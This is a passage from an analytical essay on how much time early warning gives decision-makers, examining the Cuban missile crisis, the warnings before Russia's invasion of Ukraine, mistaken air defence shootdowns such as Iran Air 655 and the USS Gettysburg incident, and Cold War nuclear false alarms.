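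But the records of the first day support them, and so does the reaction of congressional leaders, who heard the news a few hours before the speech. Several wanted an attack or an invasion. The president remarked afterwards that they had reacted much as his own advisers had on the first Tuesday. Those leaders may already have been more hawkish, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the advisers' first preference wasn't peculiar to that group.

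Kennedy preserved the extra days by keeping the discovery secret. He said nothing about the photographs to Gromyko, partly because revealing them might have given the Soviets the initiative before he had settled on a plan. He kept to his campaign schedule, and nine officials and a driver once squeezed into a single car so that nobody would notice a line of limousines. In the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, panicked because the speech came before his missiles were ready to fire. Without the photographs, American officials might well have learned of the missiles only once they were ready. Agents in Cuba had sent reports of missiles in September, but most were false, and intelligence officials didn't think the reports were reliable enough to pass to the president.

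Once the crisis was public, time ran short again, partly because Washington set a deadline. On Saturday 27 October, after a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles. The commitment arrived on Sunday morning.

### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then sent most of them back to base. The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence noticed some soldiers and equipment had stayed behind, which would make a later mobilisation quicker. In October, senior officials brought President Biden an analysis that amounted to Russia's plans for a full-scale invasion. They had compiled it from satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources, according to a Washington Post account that Energy Bulletin reproduced.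 The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered* says the officials could not tell exactly when the attack would come.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the four months before the invasion, American and British intelligence services sent written warnings to Kyiv, as NDTV reports. Washington shared far more intelligence than usual with France, Germany and the European Union, and then began to publish edited versions of its findings. Jens Stoltenberg, the head of NATO, told reporters that the alliance had exposed Russian attempts to create a pretext for an invasion because it hoped this would make one less likely (Stars and Stripes, 2022). The publicity did not prevent the invasion, but NDU Press (2023) judged it more successful at persuading sceptical governments that the threat was close, and so at getting preparations for a joint response started.

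Many governments were slow to believe the warning of a Russian invasion. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) quotes a senior European diplomat who told the Associated Press in November that his side could see the troops but no sign that Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, meant to use them. It also reports that Germany blocked efforts at NATO to help Ukraine get military equipment. Hardly anyone disputed the build-up that satellites had shown. But as War on the Rocks explains, it is fairly easy to detect soldiers and equipment and much harder to judge what a government intends to do with them. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* raises the possibility that the troops could also have been there to put pressure on Ukraine in negotiations. Critics of the warning remembered that American and British agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons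 before the 2003 war, and the spring build-up had just ended without an attack.

More evidence might not have changed their minds. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that the United States had not held back anything that would have made the difference. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Berlin had expected some military action but not an attack on the capital, and Germany's intelligence chief, who was in Kyiv on the day of the invasion, had to escape by road with Polish help. In the formula for deliberation time, verification used up nearly all the months that detection had provided, and *D* was zero for governments that doubted the warning until the attack began.

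Governments would have seen the troop build-up even without the secret intelligence, because it was visible in openly available images. But they would have lacked the argument about Russia's intent, and so would have had much less time to plan sanctions and aid before the fighting started. Russia knew about the warning because the United States had published it, but this does not seem to have hurried Putin, who still controlled the invasion date. Stoltenberg said that the Russians did what they had been planning for a long time.

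### What made the time usable

In all three cases the opponent needed time to prepare or arrive, and early detection did not shorten that time. Secrecy mattered more in some cases than in others. Bombers already crossing the Channel could not go much faster once radar had found them. Soviet crews in Cuba could have worked faster or hidden the missiles, so Kennedy had to keep quiet. Publishing the warning about Ukraine did not reduce the time available, because Russia was following its own plan and the people giving the warning were not about to attack Russia.

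The governments could also take useful steps and adjust them afterwards. A fighter squadron could land again, the navy could let a ship through, and allies could prepare sanctions without imposing them. An irreversible early response, such as launching a missile, would have needed much stronger evidence. Finally, people had to believe what they were told. Dowding's controllers had practised with radar for years before they relied on it, and Kennedy's advisers trusted their photo analysts, but several European governments did not trust the American assessment of Putin.

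The speed of a threat matters less when the response can be reversed. The threats in these cases were only partly slow: Dowding's controllers had twenty minutes of warning, less than the 26 minutes that Blair's timetable gives for a Russian missile attack. They were still under less pressure to be right first time, because they could recall their fighters and a president cannot recall a missile. A sceptic could still object that threats will be faster, and that people will no longer do the analysis, when machines are doing the sensing and perhaps the attacking.

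Replacing the human analysts with software would have helped in some cases. Faster filtering might have caught more of the high-altitude raids, though not the ones that radar missed altogether. Software that could read the Cuban photographs in an hour would have got them to Kennedy up to two days sooner. He might have spent those days deliberating, or his advisers might have pressed for an air strike on Sunday instead of Tuesday. Software would have gained very little time in the case of Ukraine, because the dispute was about intent. A government that doubted experienced analysts with satellite images would have had little reason to trust software's assessment sooner.

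The objection applies more strongly to the choice of examples. These cases are famous partly because the warnings proved right, and three cases cannot show how often early detection gives leaders more time. Robert Kennedy believed that most great crises leave time to deliberate, but he was writing in the 1960s about crises between governments. Even in Cuba, leaders had time because the missiles were unfinished. If the U-2 had photographed them ready to fire, McNamara's deadline for an air strike would have passed before the first meeting began.

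## Air defence crews and the seconds before firing

The pilots Dowding's controllers sent up in 1940 could look at an aircraft before shooting at it. Modern air defence crews mostly fire missiles at symbols on a screen, and they may have a minute or less to find out that a symbol is an airliner or a friendly jet. Investigators have reconstructed several cases where crews fired on one by mistake, in enough detail to examine the role of speed. Crews had little time in most of these cases, but fast sensors were rarely the reason.

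### From radar echo to missile

A radar detects an aircraft when a radio pulse bounces off it and returns. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. Both steps take seconds, and neither shows the crew what kind of aircraft it is. In 1988, radar operators on the American cruiser USS Vincennes couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

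Crews therefore identify aircraft by indirect clues. The quickest comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal for a transponder on the aircraft to answer. Crews also check airline timetables and air corridors, listen for military radar signals, call the pilot by radio and watch how the aircraft flies. These clues are more useful for confirming that an aircraft is friendly than for proving that it is hostile. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or it may have a broken transponder or a busy pilot.

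If the crew decide that the track is a threat, they assign it to a launcher and fire. The system and its settings determine how much of this is automated. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the two modes of this system, the US Army's main ground-based air defence. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it will launch a missile if the operator is still deciding when time runs out.

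The Army uses Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles because people can't carry out all the steps fast enough. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four for another. Engineers adapted the automatic firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for a target.

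The time a crew has to decide depends on how far away the threat is when they detect it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radar picks up an aircraft 50 miles away, closing at 6 miles a minute, that could fire its own missile from 14 miles. The aircraft will be within firing range in 6 minutes. If an interceptor takes half a minute to fly 14 miles, it must be launched within 5.5 minutes of detection to reach the aircraft by then. A radar with twice the range would give the crew more than eight extra minutes. But it would give them no extra time if the aircraft had taken off only 50 miles away, or if the threat was a cruise missile flying so low that the curve of the earth hid it until the last 15 miles.

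Waiting can also look reckless because one of the two possible mistakes could kill far more people than the other. The MIT presentation estimates that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever the chance of a real missile was above about 1%. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to about 22%. Both calculations assume that the crew must choose now and will learn nothing from a few more seconds of tracking.

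The US Navy had recent experience of waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Afterwards the Navy told its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could check the crew's memories against recordings from Aegis, the system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The table compares the two, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

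| Time | Distance | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters they meant to fire at 20 miles; one officer said it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire; one operator reported that the aircraft was descending |
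| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Began repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its assigned corridor. All 290 people on board died.

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but he kept his IFF equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. A warplane on the ground there could have sent the code, and the weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far. The operator had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

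The altitude reports are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have mixed up the figures for range and altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The specialists also mentioned fatigue and stress.

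A faster radar would not have given the crew more time, because Aegis detected the airliner almost as soon as it took off. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that the system's long-range radar normally gives operators more time to gather data and make considered judgments, but couldn't do so this close to an airfield.

The crew also lost much of the time the radar provided. They took 7 minutes and 5 seconds from detecting the aircraft to deciding to fire. Fogarty estimated that Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for only the last 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Rogers spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun, while the ship turned so sharply that books fell off the desks. He didn't check the aircraft's altitude himself, and the large screens in front of him could not show it in real time. His air defence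 adviser could have checked it on his own console, but passed on the petty officer's reports without looking.

Rogers also waited longer than he had planned. He had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until about 10 because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. He gained roughly a minute and a half, but in that time his crew gave him worse information than he already had. Bernanke's rule for when to wait assumes that the next report may reveal a mistake, whereas these reports reinforced the mistake.

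The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft heading straight for him and ignoring every warning. The warnings may have been of little use. Fogarty found that the wording didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

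These officers were judging their own service, and they cleared Rogers of blame. Even so, Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Some of the false information also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its usual corridor.

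The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had nearly as long to watch the same aircraft and judged it harmless. In his control room, people were shouting that it was an airliner. His decision was easier because the plane was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle. But his judgment suggests that a calmer crew could have identified the plane correctly in the time available.

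### Patriot in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread equipment that was working well. In the two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system itself misidentified the target.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

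A little more time would probably have saved the aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Both choices set a low threshold for firing, and the Army could have changed either before the war.

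The crew also had few ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They hadn't loaded one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without alerting the aircraft's crew. The supposed missile threatened mainly the battery, so the argument that holding fire might lead to thousands of deaths did not apply.

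Commanders responded by adding a delay. Hawley writes that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

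The delay gave the officer time to think, and he used it to order what he believed was a harmless precaution. He either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed IFF equipment that performed very poorly, weak links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier will produce many false targets. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile.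 There would then be about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls this 18% rate unacceptable, and it is the figure that matters to an operator deciding whether to believe the screen. For a pilot wondering whether it is safe to fly home, what matters is the rate per sortie, which was about one in 20,000 for coalition aircraft.

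The operators were in a poor position to judge. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley argues that supervising an automatic system is harder than operating one by hand, because people have to stay alert while nothing happens and then quickly understand a situation they have not been following. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

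Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he is hardly neutral, but the Defense Science Board's findings largely agree with his. He thinks that an operator without enough training adds almost nothing, and that the system is then automatic regardless of the rules. If he is right, another minute would help such operators only if they knew what to check. The Army's training had encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

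### Flight PS752

An Iranian air defence crew made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its crews were expecting retaliation. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 left Tehran about an hour late. Roughly three minutes after take-off, a Revolutionary Guards unit fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.

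Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He said the operator needed approval to fire but couldn't reach his superiors. Iran's civil aviation investigators later reported that the unit had moved without realigning its radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was leaving Tehran but seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission.

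The ten-second figure comes from the head of the organisation that fired, which had an interest in making the decision sound impossible. Even if the figure is accurate, it is the time an operator would have against a cruise missile. This operator had misidentified an airliner that would have flown past, so he did not actually face that deadline. A faster radar with the same alignment error would only have given him the same wrong information sooner. A working link to headquarters would have helped more, especially since other airliners had left Tehran safely that night.

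### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two of the Truman's F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. They destroyed one, whose aviators ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other.

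The trouble began hours before the shots. Marine Corps Times, drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, gives this sequence for 21 December, in GMT:

- At about 17:00 the carrier launched air strikes on Yemen. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg was without Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions.
- The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so commanders switched more of the strike jets to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.
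- As the jets came back to land, watchstanders on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft were already down. They labelled two of those still flying "unknown".
- Between 23:25 and 23:26 the Gettysburg fired one missile at each. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."
- For almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the strike group's battle watch captain did not order the ship to stop.

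As the jets returned, the ship was changing watches and had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's IFF was also malfunctioning and that the people on duty didn't know it. They therefore attributed the lack of a friendly reply to the aircraft rather than to their own equipment.

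The investigation found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", and that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of supply ships to refuel the group.

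This is strong evidence that speed alone doesn't explain the shootdown. But the finding about time covers the whole strike group, and the captain may have had much less. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offers a possible reason in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the findings came out and relied on unnamed sources. By his account, at least one operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. When the radar found the jet again afterwards, the crew took it for a new missile. If so, the crew lost both the identification and the time to repeat it because of the gap in radar coverage, and uninterrupted sensing would have given them longer to decide.

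Eyer also suspected that the Navy would blame one captain for equipment and training problems throughout the fleet. The published findings partly address that concern. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk properly, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The IFF problem also affected other ships. Business Insider adds that fatigue may have played a part. The crew had recently been fighting off real missiles and drones, which made it easy to believe that another missile was coming.

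The five minutes after the first shot are at least as troubling as the decision to fire. The second shot came within about a minute of the first, and the group's commanders might have prevented it if they had reacted faster. The Gettysburg needed more time before it fired, and its strike group also needed a way to stop the firing sooner.

Three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. We can't tell whether a shortage of time, faulty identification or poor coordination was to blame without an investigators' timeline like those for the Vincennes and the Gettysburg.

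### What fast automation stopped

Crews using the same kinds of system have also stopped attacks that nobody could have defeated by hand. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths among coalition forces. It acknowledged that these missiles were fairly slow and stayed in one piece, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 war.

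According to Marine Corps Times, the Houthis tried to attack American naval forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident. Earlier on the night of the incident, the strike group's ships and aircraft had shot down several drones and an anti-ship cruise missile. A captain who demanded certainty about every track would eventually have let a drone or missile through.

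Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticisms. He thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many missiles arrive together, because operators who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. He says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the extra checking would have done.

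For these weapons, fast sensing and automation make defence possible but still give crews little time to think. How much protection they provide for each mistaken shot depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. An automatic mode makes sense against a salvo of ballistic missiles in airspace closed to other traffic. It is much harder to justify when there are thousands of friendly flights and about one missile every three days, as in Iraq. Crews can change modes as conditions change, but only if they know which mode the system is in.

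### Hitting a rocket while it is still burning

Ballistic missile defence leaves even less time to decide when the target is a missile that has just taken off. In the boost phase, while its engines are burning, a missile is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads and decoys. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, includes plans for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles at this stage. Better infrared satellites are essential to the plan because a missile must be detected before an interceptor can be sent after it.

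Intercepting a missile while its engines are still burning would leave very little time to decide. In Blair's timetable, satellites detect a launch at about minute 1, and the engines can burn out by minute 4. If an interceptor needed two minutes to reach the missile (an invented figure), it would have to launch by minute 2, leaving one minute to process the signal, check it and decide. Existing warning teams take about three minutes for the checking alone.

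Faster sensors would help a little. Detecting the launch after 20 seconds instead of a minute would add 40 seconds, but an opponent could take away a minute by building rockets that burn for three minutes instead of four. Putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one was always closer, might help more than improving the satellites, because cutting an interceptor's flight from two minutes to one would move the deadline a minute later. That would probably require many more interceptors, since each spends most of its orbit far from any given launch site.

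Either way, there would be no time to brief a president, so officials would have to decide in advance when officers or software could fire. Such advance permission may be easier to accept than automatic nuclear retaliation, because an interceptor launched at a false alarm would usually hit nothing. But one launched at a rocket carrying a satellite, or at a missile test, would destroy another country's property and might look like the start of a war.

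Leaders would be under less pressure if they had other defences to fall back on. A missile that gets through the boost phase takes another 20 minutes or more to reach the United States from Russia, and other interceptors can try to hit it on the way. Missing the first deadline would lose the best chance of stopping it, but later chances would remain. Officials could therefore set a stricter rule for the orbiting interceptors, such as firing only when several rockets rise together from known missile bases. They would have months to debate that rule before a launch.

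## False alarms in nuclear early warning

The United States and the Soviet Union both built warning systems good enough to make launch on warning possible, and both systems later gave false alarms of attack. Declassified memos show, sometimes minute by minute, how long American officers took to dismiss the alarms and what their forces did in the meantime.

### From fifteen minutes of warning to thirty

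In the late 1950s, the first definite sign of a Soviet missile attack on the United States would have been the explosions. In the early 1960s, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of large radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, began to give about 15 minutes of warning. Infrared satellites followed in the early 1970s. They gave 25 to 30 minutes, most of an ICBM's flight, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that gets government records declassified.

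In 1960, Schelling criticised the idea of using such minutes to launch on warning. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, had briefed President Eisenhower on it in June 1959. Planners at the National Security Council objected that 15 minutes was hardly enough to assess a warning, decide and send an order, and that missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back.

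McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought launch on warning was possible but a bad idea. In November 1961 he told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to call a conference, send an order and launch every bomber on alert along with many of the missiles. According to a witness, he was furious when a general used launch on warning to argue for the satellites. He said the country would never do it while he was in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough survived. In 1962 he blocked the satellites, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. This was the choice Schelling had recommended two years earlier, to spend on survival instead of warning.

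Later officials reversed it. Blair served in a launch crew from 1972 to 1974, as the satellites came into use, and recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times. By 1979 the nuclear war plan included the option. A 1975 RAND study estimated that the missiles would be high in the air about seven minutes after a president's decision. That left eight minutes for everything else with only the radars, and 18 to 23 minutes with the satellites.

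Soviet planning seems to have changed in the same way, though the Archive warns that little documentation is available. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials valued the option of riding out an attack because it would give leaders time to decide how to retaliate. They didn't think their warning systems were good enough to justify a quick launch. As the systems improved, Blair argues, launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy. If so, better sensors helped move Soviet leaders to a plan that required a decision within minutes. Sensors weren't the only cause, since each side also worried about attacks on its silos.

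A state that is prepared to ride out an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. Its leaders will know within about half an hour, because by then any warheads will have landed, and they don't have to choose a response before that. One critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

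### The American alarms

The fullest public account of how officers handled warnings is Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). When a sensor detected something unusual, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) thought there might be a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president joined only at the third stage, a missile attack conference.

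The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also detected other sources of heat. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but had never held a missile attack conference.

The table gives the main alarms on both sides.

| Date | Cause | Time until dismissed | Steps taken meanwhile |
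|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon | Short, but no published figure | None reported |
| 3 October 1979 | Radar in Oregon tracked a rocket body falling from orbit | A few minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display | Six to eight minutes | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
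| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip put false numbers in messages | Doubted within minutes, closed after 32 | Bomber crews started engines; a command aircraft took off in the Pacific |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Doubted within minutes, closed after 17 | Bomber crews started engines |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds misled a Soviet satellite | Minutes, by the duty officer's account | None publicly known |
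| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | Minutes | Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase |

The moon alarm came from the radar at Thule, in Greenland, soon after it began operating. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. The computer may have matched the echo with a pulse sent much later, and so placed the object far closer than it was.

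At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) explained in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that, under the rules, the duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The duty officer did not do so because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

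Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it was confident and to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He noted that the White House switchboard could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. Faster communication would have given Carter more time but no useful information on which to base a decision.

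Five weeks later a simulated mass attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD and the other command posts. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to Carter, filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars and satellites that were working properly detected none. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it measures to a different point in the response.

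Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. In an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2019) says bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces did. Brown's version is probably right, even though he wanted to reassure the president. He wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted in the same memo that launching the fighters and the command aircraft needed correcting.

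The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, and UPI (2019) also gives 3 a.m. as the time of that alarm. Kimball's editorial dates the call to 3 June 1980, although the version in Global Issues, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), puts it in November. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November. Brzezinski was convinced that the country had to retaliate, but he waited for confirmation of the attack before waking the president.

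A 46-cent chip caused the June alarms. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes what happened on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles and soon after showed 200. In less than two minutes, its bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly all landed.

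Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, and the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce and varied between posts. NORAD's own screen was blank because it received data by another route, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

The attempt to close the incident caused another alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to tell everyone there was no attack. Under the procedures for such a conference, Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. A software change meant to catch the error failed to do so in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

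GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, judged in 1981 that new message formats and error checks should prevent a repeat. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The comparison takes up a little of the time the bombers have to escape.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

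The 1983 alarm came at a worse moment. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had made it a main objective not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. Records published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises that autumn as cover for an attack.

On the night of 26 September, the new satellite system, Oko, reported several launches of American Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites viewed the missile fields from a low angle, and that night sunlight on high clouds resembled rocket plumes.

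Petrov's part in this is disputed. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. When an American group honoured him in 2006 for preventing a nuclear war, Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no one person could have started or prevented one, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in making the system sound safe, and Petrov's admirers had an interest in making him sound decisive. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, treat the event as roughly equal to a threat assessment conference that never reached the leaders. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and nobody knows what Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would then have done.

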